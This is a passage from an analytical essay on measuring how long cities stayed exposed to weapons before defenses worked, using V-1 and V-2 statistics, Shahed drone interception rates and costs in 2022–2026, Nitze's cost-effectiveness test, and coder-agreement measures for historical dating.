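|---|---|---|
| First successful interception | 15–16 June 1944 | about 3 days |
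| General deployment of the planned guns and balloons | 21 June 1944 | 8 days |
| Half the bombs destroyed over a week | 13 July 1944 | 30 days |
| At least half destroyed in any weather, in Hill's judgment | mid-August 1944 | about 9 weeks |
| Three in four destroyed over a few days | end of August 1944 | about 11 weeks |
| Three in four destroyed over four weeks | not during the main attack | open |
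| No bomb reaches London | never | open |
| Abandonment of the launching ramps in France | 1 September 1944 | 80 days |
| Last flying bomb to land in Britain | 29 March 1945 | 289 days |

The deployment date is the least useful for deciding when a defense became effective. After 21 June about fifty bombs a day were still reaching London, and the defenders had to increase the number of guns and balloons several times over the next month.

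How long a defense must keep up its rate matters almost as much as the rate itself. A 70 percent test over one week ends the window in the third week of August, but the defense fails the same test a week later. With about 500 bombs arriving a week, chance alone would move the rate by only about two points, so the fall from 74 to 62 percent was real. The gunners kept improving that week, so the decline probably came from the fighters, which depended far more on good weather. Requiring the rate over four weeks would average out most spells of bad weather.

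A researcher also has to decide what counts as an attack. *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, a statistical appendix to the official history, lists about 9,000 bombs launched at Britain up to 5 September and 6,725 observed by the defenders. The defenders destroyed 3,463, which is 51 percent of those observed but only 38 percent of those launched. About a quarter of the bombs crashed or strayed before any defender recorded them. The higher figure is a fairer measure of the defenders' performance. A study of how dangerous the V-1 was should use all launches as the base, because bombs that fell into the sea on their own did no harm.

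Wartime counts ran a little high. Time's *The Score for Robots* credited fighters with 1,900 flying bombs and guns with 1,500. The official historian checked claims against civil defense reports and credited them with about 1,770 and 1,460. Newspapers reported that the defenders brought down 97 of 101 bombs on 28 August, their best day, but Hill later counted 90 of 97. Copying errors can distort the results more than wartime overcounting. Alexander's reprint of the official table gives 19,492 bombs launched over the whole campaign, but the columns add up to 10,492. Dividing by the misprint would nearly halve the defenders' success rate.

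Historians' verdicts cannot replace such figures. Historic England's *Operation Diver* describes the gunners' mission as stopping every flying bomb from reaching a British city. It also describes the battle as won, although more than 2,400 bombs reached cities.

### Why the attacks stopped

Because the capture of the launching sites ended the main V-1 attack, the end of the bombing cannot by itself show that the defense worked. But the defenders' contribution before then can be measured. The number of bombs hitting London each day is the number arriving, times the share that the defenders failed to destroy, times the share of those that actually reached the city. The appendix's counts give:

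| | 13 June–15 July | 16 July–5 September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs observed per day | 89 | 73 | −18% |
| Share not destroyed | 58% | 41% | −28% |
| Share of the undestroyed bombs that reached London | 75% | 68% | −9% |
| Bombs reaching London per day | 38 | 21 | −46% |

Better interception reduced daily hits more than either of the other changes did. The defenders may also have caused part of the fall from 75 to 68 percent, because the balloons stood close to the city and caught bombs heading for it.

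Hill reports that about one in seven of the bombs launched during the last three weeks of the main attack reached London. The French ramps had been launching about 90 a day since mid-July, so at that rate about 13 a day would have kept falling on the city if the armies had not captured the ramps. The defenders had cut the bombardment to about a third of its early level before the capture ended it.

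The retreat may also have made the defenders' last results look better than they were. From mid-August the German regiment withdrew its left flank and thinned out the rest, and bombs launched from a narrower front are easier to intercept. But on 28 August, 97 bombs approached, about as many as on an ordinary day in June, and the defenders destroyed 90. That was their best day, so it is evidence of what they could do rather than of what they usually did.

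Bombing the launching sites had much less effect. The Allies dropped nearly 98,000 tons of bombs on flying-bomb targets, more than forty times the weight of explosive that had reached London. Hill's staff found no statistical relationship between the attacks on launching sites and the rate of German fire, and the Germans said after the war that those attacks had made little difference. Raids on the underground storage depots worked better, but only briefly. After a heavy raid on 7 July, the number of flying bombs fell from about 100 a day to fewer than 70 for about ten days. The interception rate rose at the same time, because the fighters had good weather and fewer targets to chase. A smaller attack can be easier to stop, so the interception rate depends partly on the size of the attack, and a test should specify the size it assumes.

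The V-2 rocket is a strong argument against ending a vulnerability window when the attacks end. The defenders never intercepted one. General Frederick Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, proposed firing a curtain of shell fragments into the rockets' path, but scientists estimated in March 1945 that 400 shells aimed at one rocket would have at best one chance in thirty of hitting it, and the chiefs of staff refused a trial. The last V-2 fell in Britain on 27 March 1945, 200 days after the first. The last V-1 fell two days later, 289 days after the first V-1. The abandonment test therefore gives the V-2 a shorter window than the V-1, even though the gunners had learned to stop the V-1.

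When Germany stopped using the V-1 or V-2 against a particular city, it had not necessarily abandoned the weapon. Alexander records that the Germans also launched 8,696 V-1s and 1,610 V-2s at Antwerp.

If an attack ends for other reasons before the defense meets the test, the researcher should treat the window as still open on that date. Under the rule of three in four over four weeks, the V-1 window for London lasted at least 80 days, and nobody knows when the defenders would have closed it.

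### Tactics as counters

The largest single improvement against the V-1 came from moving guns that the defenders already had. In the first five weeks most of the heavy guns stood on the hills south of London, and pilots chasing bombs kept flying into their fire. On 13 July Hill and Pile decided to move the guns to the coast, with fighters operating over the sea in front of them and the land behind. The heavy guns were in action there by dawn on the 17th. The radar was unobstructed over the water, and the gunners could now use proximity fuses, which explode a shell near its target and were too dangerous to use over inhabited country. The guns had destroyed 261 bombs by 15 July and destroyed 1,198 in the next seven weeks. The share of observed bombs destroyed by fighters fell from 32 to 23 percent, as Hill had expected.

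The effects of the new fuse, the new radar and the move to the coast are hard to separate. Alexander cites an estimate that the proximity fuse was seven times as lethal as the old one. The new American radar sets had begun to arrive in late June, but the gunners needed weeks to learn to use them. On the coast the gunners' success rate rose from 10 to 17 percent in the first week and took six more weeks to reach 74 percent, so the move alone achieved only part of the gain. Air Chief Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, Hill's superior, had suggested trying the plan on a short stretch of coast first, but Hill replied that half-measures would be useless. He may well have been right, since bombs were killing people every day, but a trial would have let later researchers compare guns on the coast with guns inland.

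A researcher who counted only new devices would miss most of this. Tactics do call for caution, however, because they leave no production records to date them by and often depend on circumstances that the enemy can change. The guns could move into the open only because Allied bombing had wrecked the German transmitters that might have jammed their radar. Otherwise they would have had to stay hidden in the folds of the hills. The best rule is to count tactics on the same terms as devices and to date both by their results.

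### When a counter stops working

Windows can reopen. On 7 September 1944 Duncan Sandys, who chaired the British government's committee on the flying bomb, said, "Except possibly for a few shots, the Battle of London is over." The War Illustrated's triumphant article *The Rise and Fall of Hitler's Flying Bombs* (1944) reported the remark. The first V-2 fell on 8 September, and the flying bombs returned on 16 September.

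German bombers had been launching some V-1s since July, which approached London from the east, around the end of the line of guns. The defenders moved guns to the Thames estuary and later up the coast as far as Great Yarmouth. Between mid-September and mid-January they observed 638 bombs and destroyed 403, or 63 percent. In March 1945 the Germans launched a longer-range version from ramps in the Netherlands, and the defenders destroyed 91 of 125, or 73 percent.

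If an effective defense must destroy three in four bombs, London's window had reopened. But if the test is that no more than 15 percent may reach the target, the window stayed closed. Only about 10 percent of the bombs reached London in each of these phases, compared with 28 percent in the second half of the main attack, because many more of those that got past the defenders missed the city. The share reaching the target better measures how exposed people were, while the share destroyed better measures how good the defense was. A researcher who used the share destroyed to judge exposure could report a reopening that Londoners would not have noticed.

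Manchester had an open vulnerability window on Christmas Eve. One bomb hit the city, others fell nearby, and the raid killed 37 people. Hill immediately ordered guns to the coast facing the new route, but the Germans never tried it again, so his defense should count as untested.

Within the V-1 campaign, the test of unsustainable losses applies only to the launching aircraft. *The Flying Bomb* reports that from September 1944 to January 1945 the Germans lost 41 of them on operational flights and launched about 1,200 bombs. If each sortie launched one bomb, the loss rate was 3.4 percent per sortie, and only about 35 percent of crews would survive 30 sorties. However, British night fighters claimed only 16 of the 41, and flying a heavily loaded bomber low over the sea at night was dangerous in itself. The unit was also short of fuel, and the evidence does not settle whether losses, lack of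 fuel or the collapse of the wider war effort ended its operations in January 1945.

A vulnerability window that closes and later reopens needs more than one closing date. Suppose a weapon has no effective defense for three years, defenders then keep it in check for ten, the attacker finds a way around their defense, and the defenders need two more years to recover. The lag is three years to the first closing, fifteen to the last, and five counting only the years of exposure. The time to the first closing measures how fast defenders solve a new problem, but the total exposure is a better basis for comparing how long people went unprotected. The time to the last closing includes the ten years of effective defense, so it is rarely worth using alone.

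The researcher must also decide whether the attacker has improved the old weapon or built a new one. The rule used to choose the weapon applies here too. The air-launched V-1 belongs in the same row as the original because the defenders met it with the same guns in new positions. The V-2 has its own row because stopping it required a defense that did not exist.

### Deterrence and treaties

Some weapons stop killing people although nobody can intercept them, because their owners fear retaliation or have agreed not to use them. Deterrence can keep a city safe for decades, so this arguably closes the vulnerability window. As with matching, though, that safety depends on the attacker's decision, which can change within hours.

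The prospect of more bombing did not deter Germany from launching the V-1 in June 1944, when the Allies were already bombing its cities heavily. Hill thought the urge to strike back was probably part of the motive.

Deterrence is also hard to prove. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it in battle against the other. Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation, but gas was also awkward for armies on the move, and soldiers carried masks. A researcher who treated every unused weapon as deterred would overlook the mask's role as a defense and count a weapon that nobody wanted to use as a success for deterrence.

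Treaties are easier to date than deterrence, and they do more when the parties destroy the weapon. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 they had done so under each other's inspection. Neither could then use such a missile without first building one, which would give the other side time to respond. But the treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew, and both countries were again free to build the missiles. Even while the treaty was in force, European cities remained exposed to longer-range missiles and to bombs from aircraft.

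A signed treaty is a much less effective defense without inspections. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program.

When deterrence or a treaty restrains an attacker, the most accurate way to record it is as a suspension. The window stays open, and separate columns give the dates the restraint began and ended. A treaty suspension should start when inspectors confirm that the weapons are gone. A deterrence suspension starts when the defender can retaliate, and the researcher should mark that date as a judgment. An entry for Soviet cities and the atomic bomb would give 1945 as the start date, no end date, and a suspension beginning at some disputed point after the Soviet test of 1949, since the Soviet Union could not reliably strike the United States with its first few bombs.

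## Counting partial defenses and defenses that cost too much

Most defenses improve gradually, as Britain's guns did against the V-1, so setting a single end date for the window implies that the weapon went from unstoppable to beaten overnight. Cost also makes the end date hard to set, because a defender may be able to stop a weapon long before it can afford to keep doing so. A researcher can record several end dates or measure how exposed people were throughout the window, and preferably do both.

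### Three end dates

Three dates are usually enough to account for partial and costly defenses. The first partial counter is the date when a defense first measurably reduces harm. The effective counter is the usual end date of the window. The affordable counter is the earliest date when a defense meets the stated test at a price the defender can keep paying.

The lag to the first partial counter is often close to zero, because a country's existing guns, fighters and shelters usually help somewhat. This lag is a poor measure of how fast defenders solved the problem, but it separates weapons like the V-1 from weapons like the V-2, which nobody ever shot down. The affordable counter can arrive on the same day as the effective one, or never. A cheap counter that fails the effectiveness test, such as a barrage balloon, does not count as affordable.

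### Measuring exposure as an area

Let V(t) be the residual vulnerability at time t. If the window lasts from time 0 to time T, the equivalent time of full exposure is the area under the curve:

E = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> V(t) dt

When V changes in steps, the integral is the sum of each level times how long it lasted. Suppose 90 percent of attacks succeed for the first 6 months and 50 percent for the next 12, and then the defenders meet their test. The area is 0.9 × 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 11.4 months, so over the 18-month window people were exposed as much as if they had spent 11.4 months with no defense. For the V-1, 58 percent of observed bombs escaped destruction for 33 days and 41 percent for the next 52, which gives about 40 days of full exposure in 85.

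The area should be summed only until the defense meets the test for an effective counter, because a remaining exposure of 5 percent would otherwise add a full year to the total every twenty years. The exception is a weapon so destructive that the last 5 percent matters. For a window that is still open, the area so far is a minimum. The area should be reported with the length of the window, since an area of 11.4 months could mean 11.4 months of full exposure or nine and a half years at 10 percent.

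The area also weights every month equally, regardless of how many attacks occurred. Suppose the attacker in the example above made 10 attacks a month at first and 100 a month later. Then 54 attacks succeeded in the first 6 months and 600 in the next 12, so most of the damage came after the defense had improved. Multiplying V(t) by the number of attacks at each time before adding up gives a better measure of harm. The unweighted area is better for measuring how fast defenders learn, because the attacker chooses the number of attacks.

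### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio has to count the shots that miss as well as the one that hits:

cost-exchange ratio = (interceptor cost × shots per kill) ÷ weapon cost

A ratio above 1 means the defender pays more than the attacker. If each shot has the same chance p of hitting and the defender keeps firing until one hits, the average number of shots per kill is 1/p. An interceptor that costs $100,000 and hits half the time therefore costs $200,000 per kill, and against a $50,000 weapon the ratio is 4.

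Both prices are hard to establish. The Kyiv Independent notes that the cost of a Shahed drone depends on when Russia acquired it and on whether one counts the original price or the replacement price. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) reports that Russia paid $200,000 for each imported drone and later cut the cost to $35,000 by making them itself. If a $430,000 missile needed one shot per kill, its cost ratio would have been about 2 against the imported drone and about 12 against the Russian-made one. By this measure, the defense would have become about six times worse although the missile had not changed.

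### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, Ronald Reagan's special adviser on arms control, gave the best-known rule for when a defense is cheap enough. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he spoke to the World Affairs Council in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. Washington was then divided over the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", Reagan's research program for a shield against nuclear missiles. Nitze said that a new defense had to be "cost effective at the margin", meaning cheap enough to expand that the other side has "no incentive to add additional offensive capability". *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) also quotes his 1986 restatement, under which the defense must stay effective for less than the attacker would spend on countermeasures and extra missiles. Otherwise, Nitze feared, building the defense would only encourage the other side to build more weapons.

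The phrase "at the margin" makes Nitze's test stricter than an ordinary cost-exchange ratio. Suppose each interceptor hits 70 percent of the time and the defender fires two at every incoming missile. Of 100 missiles, 9 get through, and the defender has fired 200 interceptors to destroy 91. If the attacker sends 200 missiles instead, the defender can hold the number getting through at 9 only by firing a third interceptor at about 143 of them. That takes 543 interceptors in all, 343 of them for the second hundred missiles. If a missile costs as much as two and a half interceptors, the cost-exchange ratio is about 0.9 for the first hundred and 1.4 for the second. The defense fails Nitze's test because stopping the second hundred missiles costs more than the missiles themselves.

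A radar that the defender has already built, however, adds nothing to the cost of stopping one more missile, so a defense with high fixed costs can still pass a test based on marginal cost.

Within two months, officials were backing away from the test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Standards for ‘Star Wars’ Modified* (1985), Under Secretary of Defense Fred Ikle said a defense costing 10 percent or even 100 percent more than the offense should not be ruled out for that reason. An unnamed State Department official argued that the United States was richer than the Soviet Union and could afford to pay more. Nitze said he disagreed with that official and believed everyone else in the administration did too.

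### When a losing exchange is still worth it

Costlow, a former Pentagon missile defense official, thinks people give Nitze's rule far too much weight. He argues that it assumes the attacker knows the true ratio, wants to spend enough to beat the defense, has the money to do so, and doubts it can already get through. The United States also does not apply the rule to its other weapons. An aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion, and whatever could sink it surely costs much less. If the United States shot down ten North Korean warheads headed for its cities, nobody would complain that the interceptors cost more than the warheads.

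Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, by the US Army officer Peter Mitchell, reduces this to a rule that the interceptor's price should be compared with the loss it prevents. This can be written as an inequality. Firing is worthwhile when

p × q × D > C

where p is the chance that the interceptor works, q is the chance that the weapon would otherwise hit, D is the damage it would do, and C is the cost of the shot. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, a $430,000 missile is worth firing at a $35,000 drone if the target is worth more than about $600,000. Most power stations are.

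The US Navy's defense of Red Sea shipping against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, is an extreme case. News reports compared its $2 million interceptors with $2,000 drones, a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1. *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the interceptors protected the warships themselves and ships on a route that carried about 10 percent of the world's seaborne trade. The USS Gravely, a warship worth about $2 billion, once stopped a cruise missile with cheap gun rounds, but only after the missile had come within a mile of it.

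The reply is right about whether to fire, but it doesn't show that the defender can keep firing. CSIS concedes that the United States cannot intercept every Houthi missile over the long term, and Mitchell agrees that using a Patriot missile against a $500 drone is unsustainable. The inequality also leaves out scarcity. An interceptor used on a drone is not available for a ballistic missile that arrives an hour later, so its price can greatly understate what the defender gives up by firing it.

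The target's value is a poor test of affordability for dating a window. Nearly any defense of a city costs less than the city is worth, so the affordable date would almost always equal the effective date and the extra column would be useless. The cost-exchange ratio is a better test if it is adjusted for the wealth of each side. A defender who can spend three times as much on the contest as the attacker can sustain a ratio of up to 3. If the budgets are unknown, 1 is a reasonable limit, and readers can change it.

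### Shahed drones, 2022 to 2026

The Shahed-136 is a propeller-driven drone of Iranian design that flies up to 2,000 kilometers to a fixed set of coordinates and explodes there. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), an American group that campaigns for missile defense, says the basic version has no camera or seeker. The start date here is 28 September 2022, when the launch records that CSIS analyzed begin. Counting from when the drone was fielded would give a slightly earlier date.

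Ukraine could shoot down some of the drones from the beginning with the missiles and guns it already had. It added cheaper methods over the next two years. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* describes tens of thousands of acoustic sensors that detect the drones, software that shares their tracks, mobile gun teams, light propeller planes and electronic warfare. Electronic warfare includes spoofing, which sends a drone false satellite-navigation signals so that it flies off course.

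CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* found that about 90 percent of the drones launched up to December 2024 were shot down or otherwise failed to reach their targets. Re: Russia (2025) reports higher monthly rates from Shahed Tracker, a project that compiles Ukrainian military reports. Rates for late 2025 come from Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI*, and those for spring 2026 from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), which helps publish the monthly series. The latest figures come from the Ukrainian General Staff, as reported in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

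| Period | Share stopped | Who supplied the rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022–December 2024 | about 90% | CSIS, from Ukrainian air force reports |
| August 2024–February 2025 | 94–97% a month | Shahed Tracker, in Re: Russia |
| May and June 2025 | 82% and 86% | Shahed Tracker, in Re: Russia |
| September, October and November 2025 | 87%, 80% and 84% | Kyiv Dialogue |
| March and April 2026 | 90% and 89% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
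| October 2026 | 75% (89% of conventional drones, 66% of jet-powered ones) | Ukrainian General Staff, in UA.News |
| 22–28 November 2026 | 83% (91% of conventional drones and decoys, 77% of jet-powered ones) | Ukrainian General Staff, in UA.News |

The 2022–2025 Shahed Tracker and CSIS figures and the latest ones all come directly or indirectly from Ukraine's military, which, as the defender, has reasons to make its results look good. The denominators also differ. Russia launches unarmed decoys alongside the Shaheds, and *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that only 3,065 of that month's 5,131 drones were strike drones. If defenders had stopped 84 percent of all the drones that month, as they did in November, and all those counted as getting through had been strike drones, they would have stopped only 73 percent of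 the strike drones. Drones that get past the defenses do not always hit anything. On the night of 2 November 2026, 39 of 193 drones got through, and the air force recorded strikes at 26 places.

With these rates, the area under the curve is small, roughly 5 months of full exposure in 43. The published figures skip months, so this estimate uses residual vulnerability of 10 percent to the end of 2024, 5 percent for the next two months, 16 percent for the following year (the average of its five published months) and about 10 percent for March and April 2026. The total understates what Ukrainians experienced because it does not account for the number of launches. Russia went from about 200 launches a week in September 2024 to more than 1,000 by March 2025, and CSIS counted about 110 successful hits a week at the peak, nearly ten times the previous year's average.

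The cost of each kill depends on what the defenders fire. The table assumes one shot per kill for the missiles, which understates their cost per kill. For the interceptor drones, it uses the 70 percent success rate that Euromaidan Press (2025) reported for Ukrainian models in good conditions, or about 1.4 shots per kill. The prices of the two American missiles come from CSIS, those of the German IRIS-T and the cheap interceptor drones from Euromaidan Press, and that of the expensive interceptor drone from the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. The three price columns cover the usual range of estimates for a Shahed.

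| Interceptor | Price | Ratio if a Shahed costs $20,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | over $3 million | 150 | 86 | 60 |
| AIM-9X missile, fired from the NASAMS system | about $1 million | 50 | 29 | 20 |
| IRIS-T missile | $430,000 | 22 | 12 | 9 |
| Expensive interceptor drone | $15,000 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cheap interceptor drone | $3,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

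CSIS puts the loss from using an AIM-9X against a Shahed at over $600,000. It seems to have subtracted from the missile's price the $350,000 that Russia spends per target hit when nine in ten drones fail. But the missile destroys one drone, which costs $35,000, so the loss per exchange is closer to $1 million.

The date of the affordable counter is the hardest of the three to fix. Machine guns and jamming are cheap, but CSIS says its data were too coarse to show how many drones each method stopped. A researcher who believes that guns and jammers stopped most of them could date the affordable counter to 2024, the same year as the effective one. But the high interception rates of that period fell once Russia launched more drones and improved them. Interceptor drones costing $1,000 to $3,000 were on sale by July 2025. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles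 over past four months* (2026) reports that the defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in May 2026 that the rate at which these drones intercepted Shaheds had doubled in four months. The overall interception rate returned to 90 percent in March.

If the test is that nine drones in ten fail over a calendar month, the three end dates for the propeller-driven Shahed are these:

| End date | When | Lag from 28 September 2022 |
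|---|---|---|
| First partial counter | autumn 2022 | close to zero |
| Effective counter | no later than August 2024 | at most 23 months |
| Affordable counter | March 2026 | about 42 months |

The effective date is the latest possible one, because the 90 percent average from 2022 to 2024 means that some earlier months may have passed the test. The affordable date of March 2026 is not firm, because April missed the test by one point and a threshold of 85 percent could move the date back to September 2025, a lag of 36 months. Other defenders will have different dates. The low-cost interceptors that Western manufacturers announced in July 2026 cannot yet be used to set an end date, because Norsk Luftvern notes that most of them were still concepts.

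Ukraine's interceptors easily pass Nitze's test if Russia just adds more of the same drones, since stopping another $35,000 Shahed requires only about $4,300 worth of interceptors. Russia responded with jet-powered versions that fly at up to 600 kilometers an hour. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* reports that these have challenged interceptor drones that worked well against slower targets. Judging by the October figures, about 60 percent of that month's Shaheds had jet engines. Nitze's 1986 wording covers this case because it requires the defense to stay cheaper than both countermeasures and extra weapons.

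The jet-powered Shahed needs its own row because the same defense does well against one version and badly against the other. Russia began using it heavily against Kyiv in late summer 2026, so its window, counted from use at scale, has been open for about three months. Progress has been quick but uneven. Officials put the share stopped at 66 percent for October and 77 percent for the last full week of November, while President Volodymyr Zelenskyy put it at about 70 percent in an interview that month, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). Fighter aircraft play a large part in those interceptions. The cheap, faster interceptors are still in testing, though some have already shot down dozens of the drones. If the rate reaches 90 percent before those interceptors are available in quantity, an effective defense will again have arrived before an affordable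 one.

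## Testing whether other people reach the same dates

Coding rules keep a researcher from fitting dates to a conclusion, but a rule that seems clear to the person who wrote it may mean something else to other readers. To check, the researcher can give the same rules and sources to a second person, who dates every case without seeing the first person's answers. If the two people, called coders, reach different dates, the rule or the evidence is unclear.

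If a rule ends the V-1 window "when the defense became effective", three coders using the same official history could write mid-June 1944, the end of August and "open". Anyone with the weekly figures will write 13 July if the rule instead ends the window on the last day of the first week in which the defenders destroyed at least half the bombs they observed. A reader may still prefer a stricter test, but the disagreement will clearly be about the rule.

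### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two coders give the same answer. It makes coders look better than they are when most cases have the same answer. Suppose two coders each decide whether 20 windows have closed:

| | Coder B: closed | Coder B: open |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: closed** | 14 | 2 |
| **Coder A: open** | 2 | 2 |

They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80 percent. But each of them called 16 windows closed, and two people who wrote "closed" at random in 80 percent of cases would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

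κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. In this example it is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. The low value makes sense because both coders called only two windows open, out of six that at least one of them called open. If each coder had called ten windows open and they had still disagreed on four, agreement would still be 80 percent, but kappa would be 0.6.

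Kappa works badly for dates because it counts a one-year difference and a thirty-year difference as the same disagreement. It is simpler to report the median gap between the coders and the share of cases in which their dates fall within, say, two years of each other. Krippendorff's alpha also takes the size of the gap into account. It is 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the average squared difference between the coders' answers on the same case and D<sub>e</sub> is the average squared difference between any two answers in the whole set. Krippendorff suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between about 0.67 and 0.8.

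Alpha can mislead badly if it is calculated on the dates alone. In this invented example the coders agree on every start date:

| Start date | End date, coder A | End date, coder B | Lag, coder A | Lag, coder B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1510 | 1530 | 10 | 30 |
| 1700 | 1730 | 1710 | 30 | 10 |
| 1900 | 1920 | 1910 | 20 | 10 |
| 1950 | 1960 | 1980 | 10 | 30 |

For the end dates alpha is above 0.99, because disagreements of ten or twenty years are small compared with the centuries between the weapons. For the lags it is about −0.65, which is worse than chance. Four cases are too few for a stable figure, but a long table can also combine high agreement on dates with poor agreement on lags, so a study of lags should report agreement on the lags.

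Even perfect agreement between coders does not make a date correct. Two coders who followed Brow's reasoning about stealth would both write 2002, but their agreement would not be further evidence for that date.

### How often historians agree

Historians have already read much of the evidence, so they are one possible source of dates. Jack Levy's 1984 survey, which also collected the competing definitions of the offense-defense balance, is the best-known check on whether they agree. To cover eight centuries of land warfare, Levy went through general military histories and works on strategy, such as Quincy Wright's *A Study of War*. He noted whether each author thought the offense or the defense had the advantage and when, and compared their judgments rather than classifying the periods himself.

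For the 450 years from 1495 to 1945, his authorities agreed that the offense had the advantage in 55 years and that the defense had it in 130. At least 265 years were uncertain. They therefore agreed on at most 185 years, or 41 percent of the period, even though the question had only two main answers.

Part of the disagreement must come from the question, since the authorities had no common definition or written rule. Coders who worked from one rule and one weapon would probably agree more closely. But a researcher who takes the ends of a window from the dates one respected book gives for "the period of offensive dominance" has no reason to expect the next book to give the same years.

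### The gunpowder dispute

The early gunpowder period shows how much the dates can depend on which book a researcher uses. Most of Levy's authorities think the offense gained the advantage around 1450, when cannon were becoming able to knock down high medieval walls. Some think the defense had recovered by about 1525, while others put its recovery only in 1648, so the period lasts either about 75 or about 198 years. Averaging the two end dates gives a recovery around 1587, which neither group proposed, and a period of about 136 years.

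Both end dates coincide with the kind of event historians like to use to mark the start or end of a period. In 1525 infantry with handguns helped destroy the French cavalry at the Battle of Pavia, and in 1648 a general peace ended the Thirty Years' War. A peace treaty is not evidence that a defense worked, but there is an argument for the earlier date. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, reports that the historian Michael Howard thought the defense was dominant by 1525, partly because of the growing firepower of muskets.

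But muskets do not protect a wall against cannon. The authorities were judging land warfare as a whole, including infantry, cavalry, fortresses and supply, so neither 75 nor 198 years is the lag for siege guns. A coder dating the siege gun's window would look for the first fortifications that could withstand a large siege train. At Padua in 1509, defenders who had reinforced the city with earthworks held out against Emperor Maximilian's heavy guns until he gave up. Counting from 1450, that would close the window after about 59 years. One siege is weak evidence, and a stricter test might require that most well-defended towns held out, or that new fortresses with low, thick walls and angled bastions had spread beyond Italy. Those tests would give later dates, but two coders could at least look for the same sieges.

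### Authorities who copy one another

Levy also raised the possibility that his authorities had copied one another. If five historians knew nothing about a period and each tossed a coin to decide between offense and defense, they would all agree one time in 16, so unanimity among five independent historians is some evidence that they aren't guessing. If four of them took their view from the fifth, they would always agree, and their agreement would add no evidence to the fifth's judgment.

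A coder can reduce this problem by following the footnotes and counting authors who rely on the same earlier work as one source. Reaching the same conclusion by different reasoning is a sign of independence. Fearon, for instance, cites many historians who thought the defense was strong between 1648 and 1789. One common explanation is that armies of unwilling soldiers needed long supply lines and could not move fast. Martin van Creveld disputes this, arguing that rapid marches were possible but pointless because an invader still had to besiege fortified towns. His agreement that this was an age of sieges is stronger evidence than another author's repetition of the usual account.

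### What people believed at the time

The other problem Levy raised is that contemporaries sometimes believed the opposite of what historians now conclude. He pointed to 1870–1914 and 1930–1945. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) describes how European armies adopted offensive doctrines in the decades before the First World War, while civilian leaders and the public assumed that attackers had the advantage. Historians usually conclude that the defense was stronger, because machine guns, trenches and artillery stopped repeated attacks from 1914 on.

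Fearon thinks this judgment relies a good deal on hindsight. The European wars that leaders had seen, including Prussia's victories over Austria and France, were mostly short and ended in decisive battles. He also notes that Europe went 24 years, from 1890 to 1914, without a major war even though belief in the offensive was at its height.

In the 1930s military leaders made the opposite mistake. By the usual account, tanks gave the offense an advantage that few leaders outside Germany recognized, and Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. Fearon questions whether the tank favored attackers. Analysts of the Cold War thought that the defense had the advantage between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, even leaving nuclear weapons aside, although both sides had many tanks. If every state in the 1930s had used tanks as well as possible, the defense might have been stronger then too. On this view,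 Germany's lead in using tanks changed the balance of power between particular states but may hardly have changed the offense-defense balance.

Coders therefore need a rule for whether to judge a weapon by how both sides used it or how they could have used it. For vulnerability windows, actual use is the better choice, because French soldiers in 1940 got no protection from tactics their army had not adopted. The researcher can note separately when a counter first became possible.

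What governments believed about a window should have its own column, because they act on those beliefs. A state that wrongly thinks it is defenseless may attack first or spend heavily on a countermeasure it does not need. Evidence for this column should come from documents written before the next war, because people who write memoirs afterward tend to credit themselves with foresight. The entry for the actual window should be based on results. A coder who fills in both columns from the same history book will probably count one historian's hindsight twice.

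### Judging the balance by the wars

To avoid classifying weapons, Fearon proposed judging the offense-defense balance by the wars of a period. He thought it almost impossible to add up the effects of new weapons, because they arrive together, affect different states differently, and help attackers or defenders depending on how armies use them. By his measure, the defense has the advantage if wars are long and settled by attrition, and the offense has it if they are short and settled by decisive battles between roughly equal opponents.

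He took his data from a list of great-power wars that Levy had compiled separately from the survey of historians, and compared the years before the French Revolution with the century after Napoleon:

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving at least one great power | 32 | 18 |
| Their average length | 5.3 years | 1.0 year |
| Their median length | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 | 4 |
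| Their median length | 6 years | 0.4 years |

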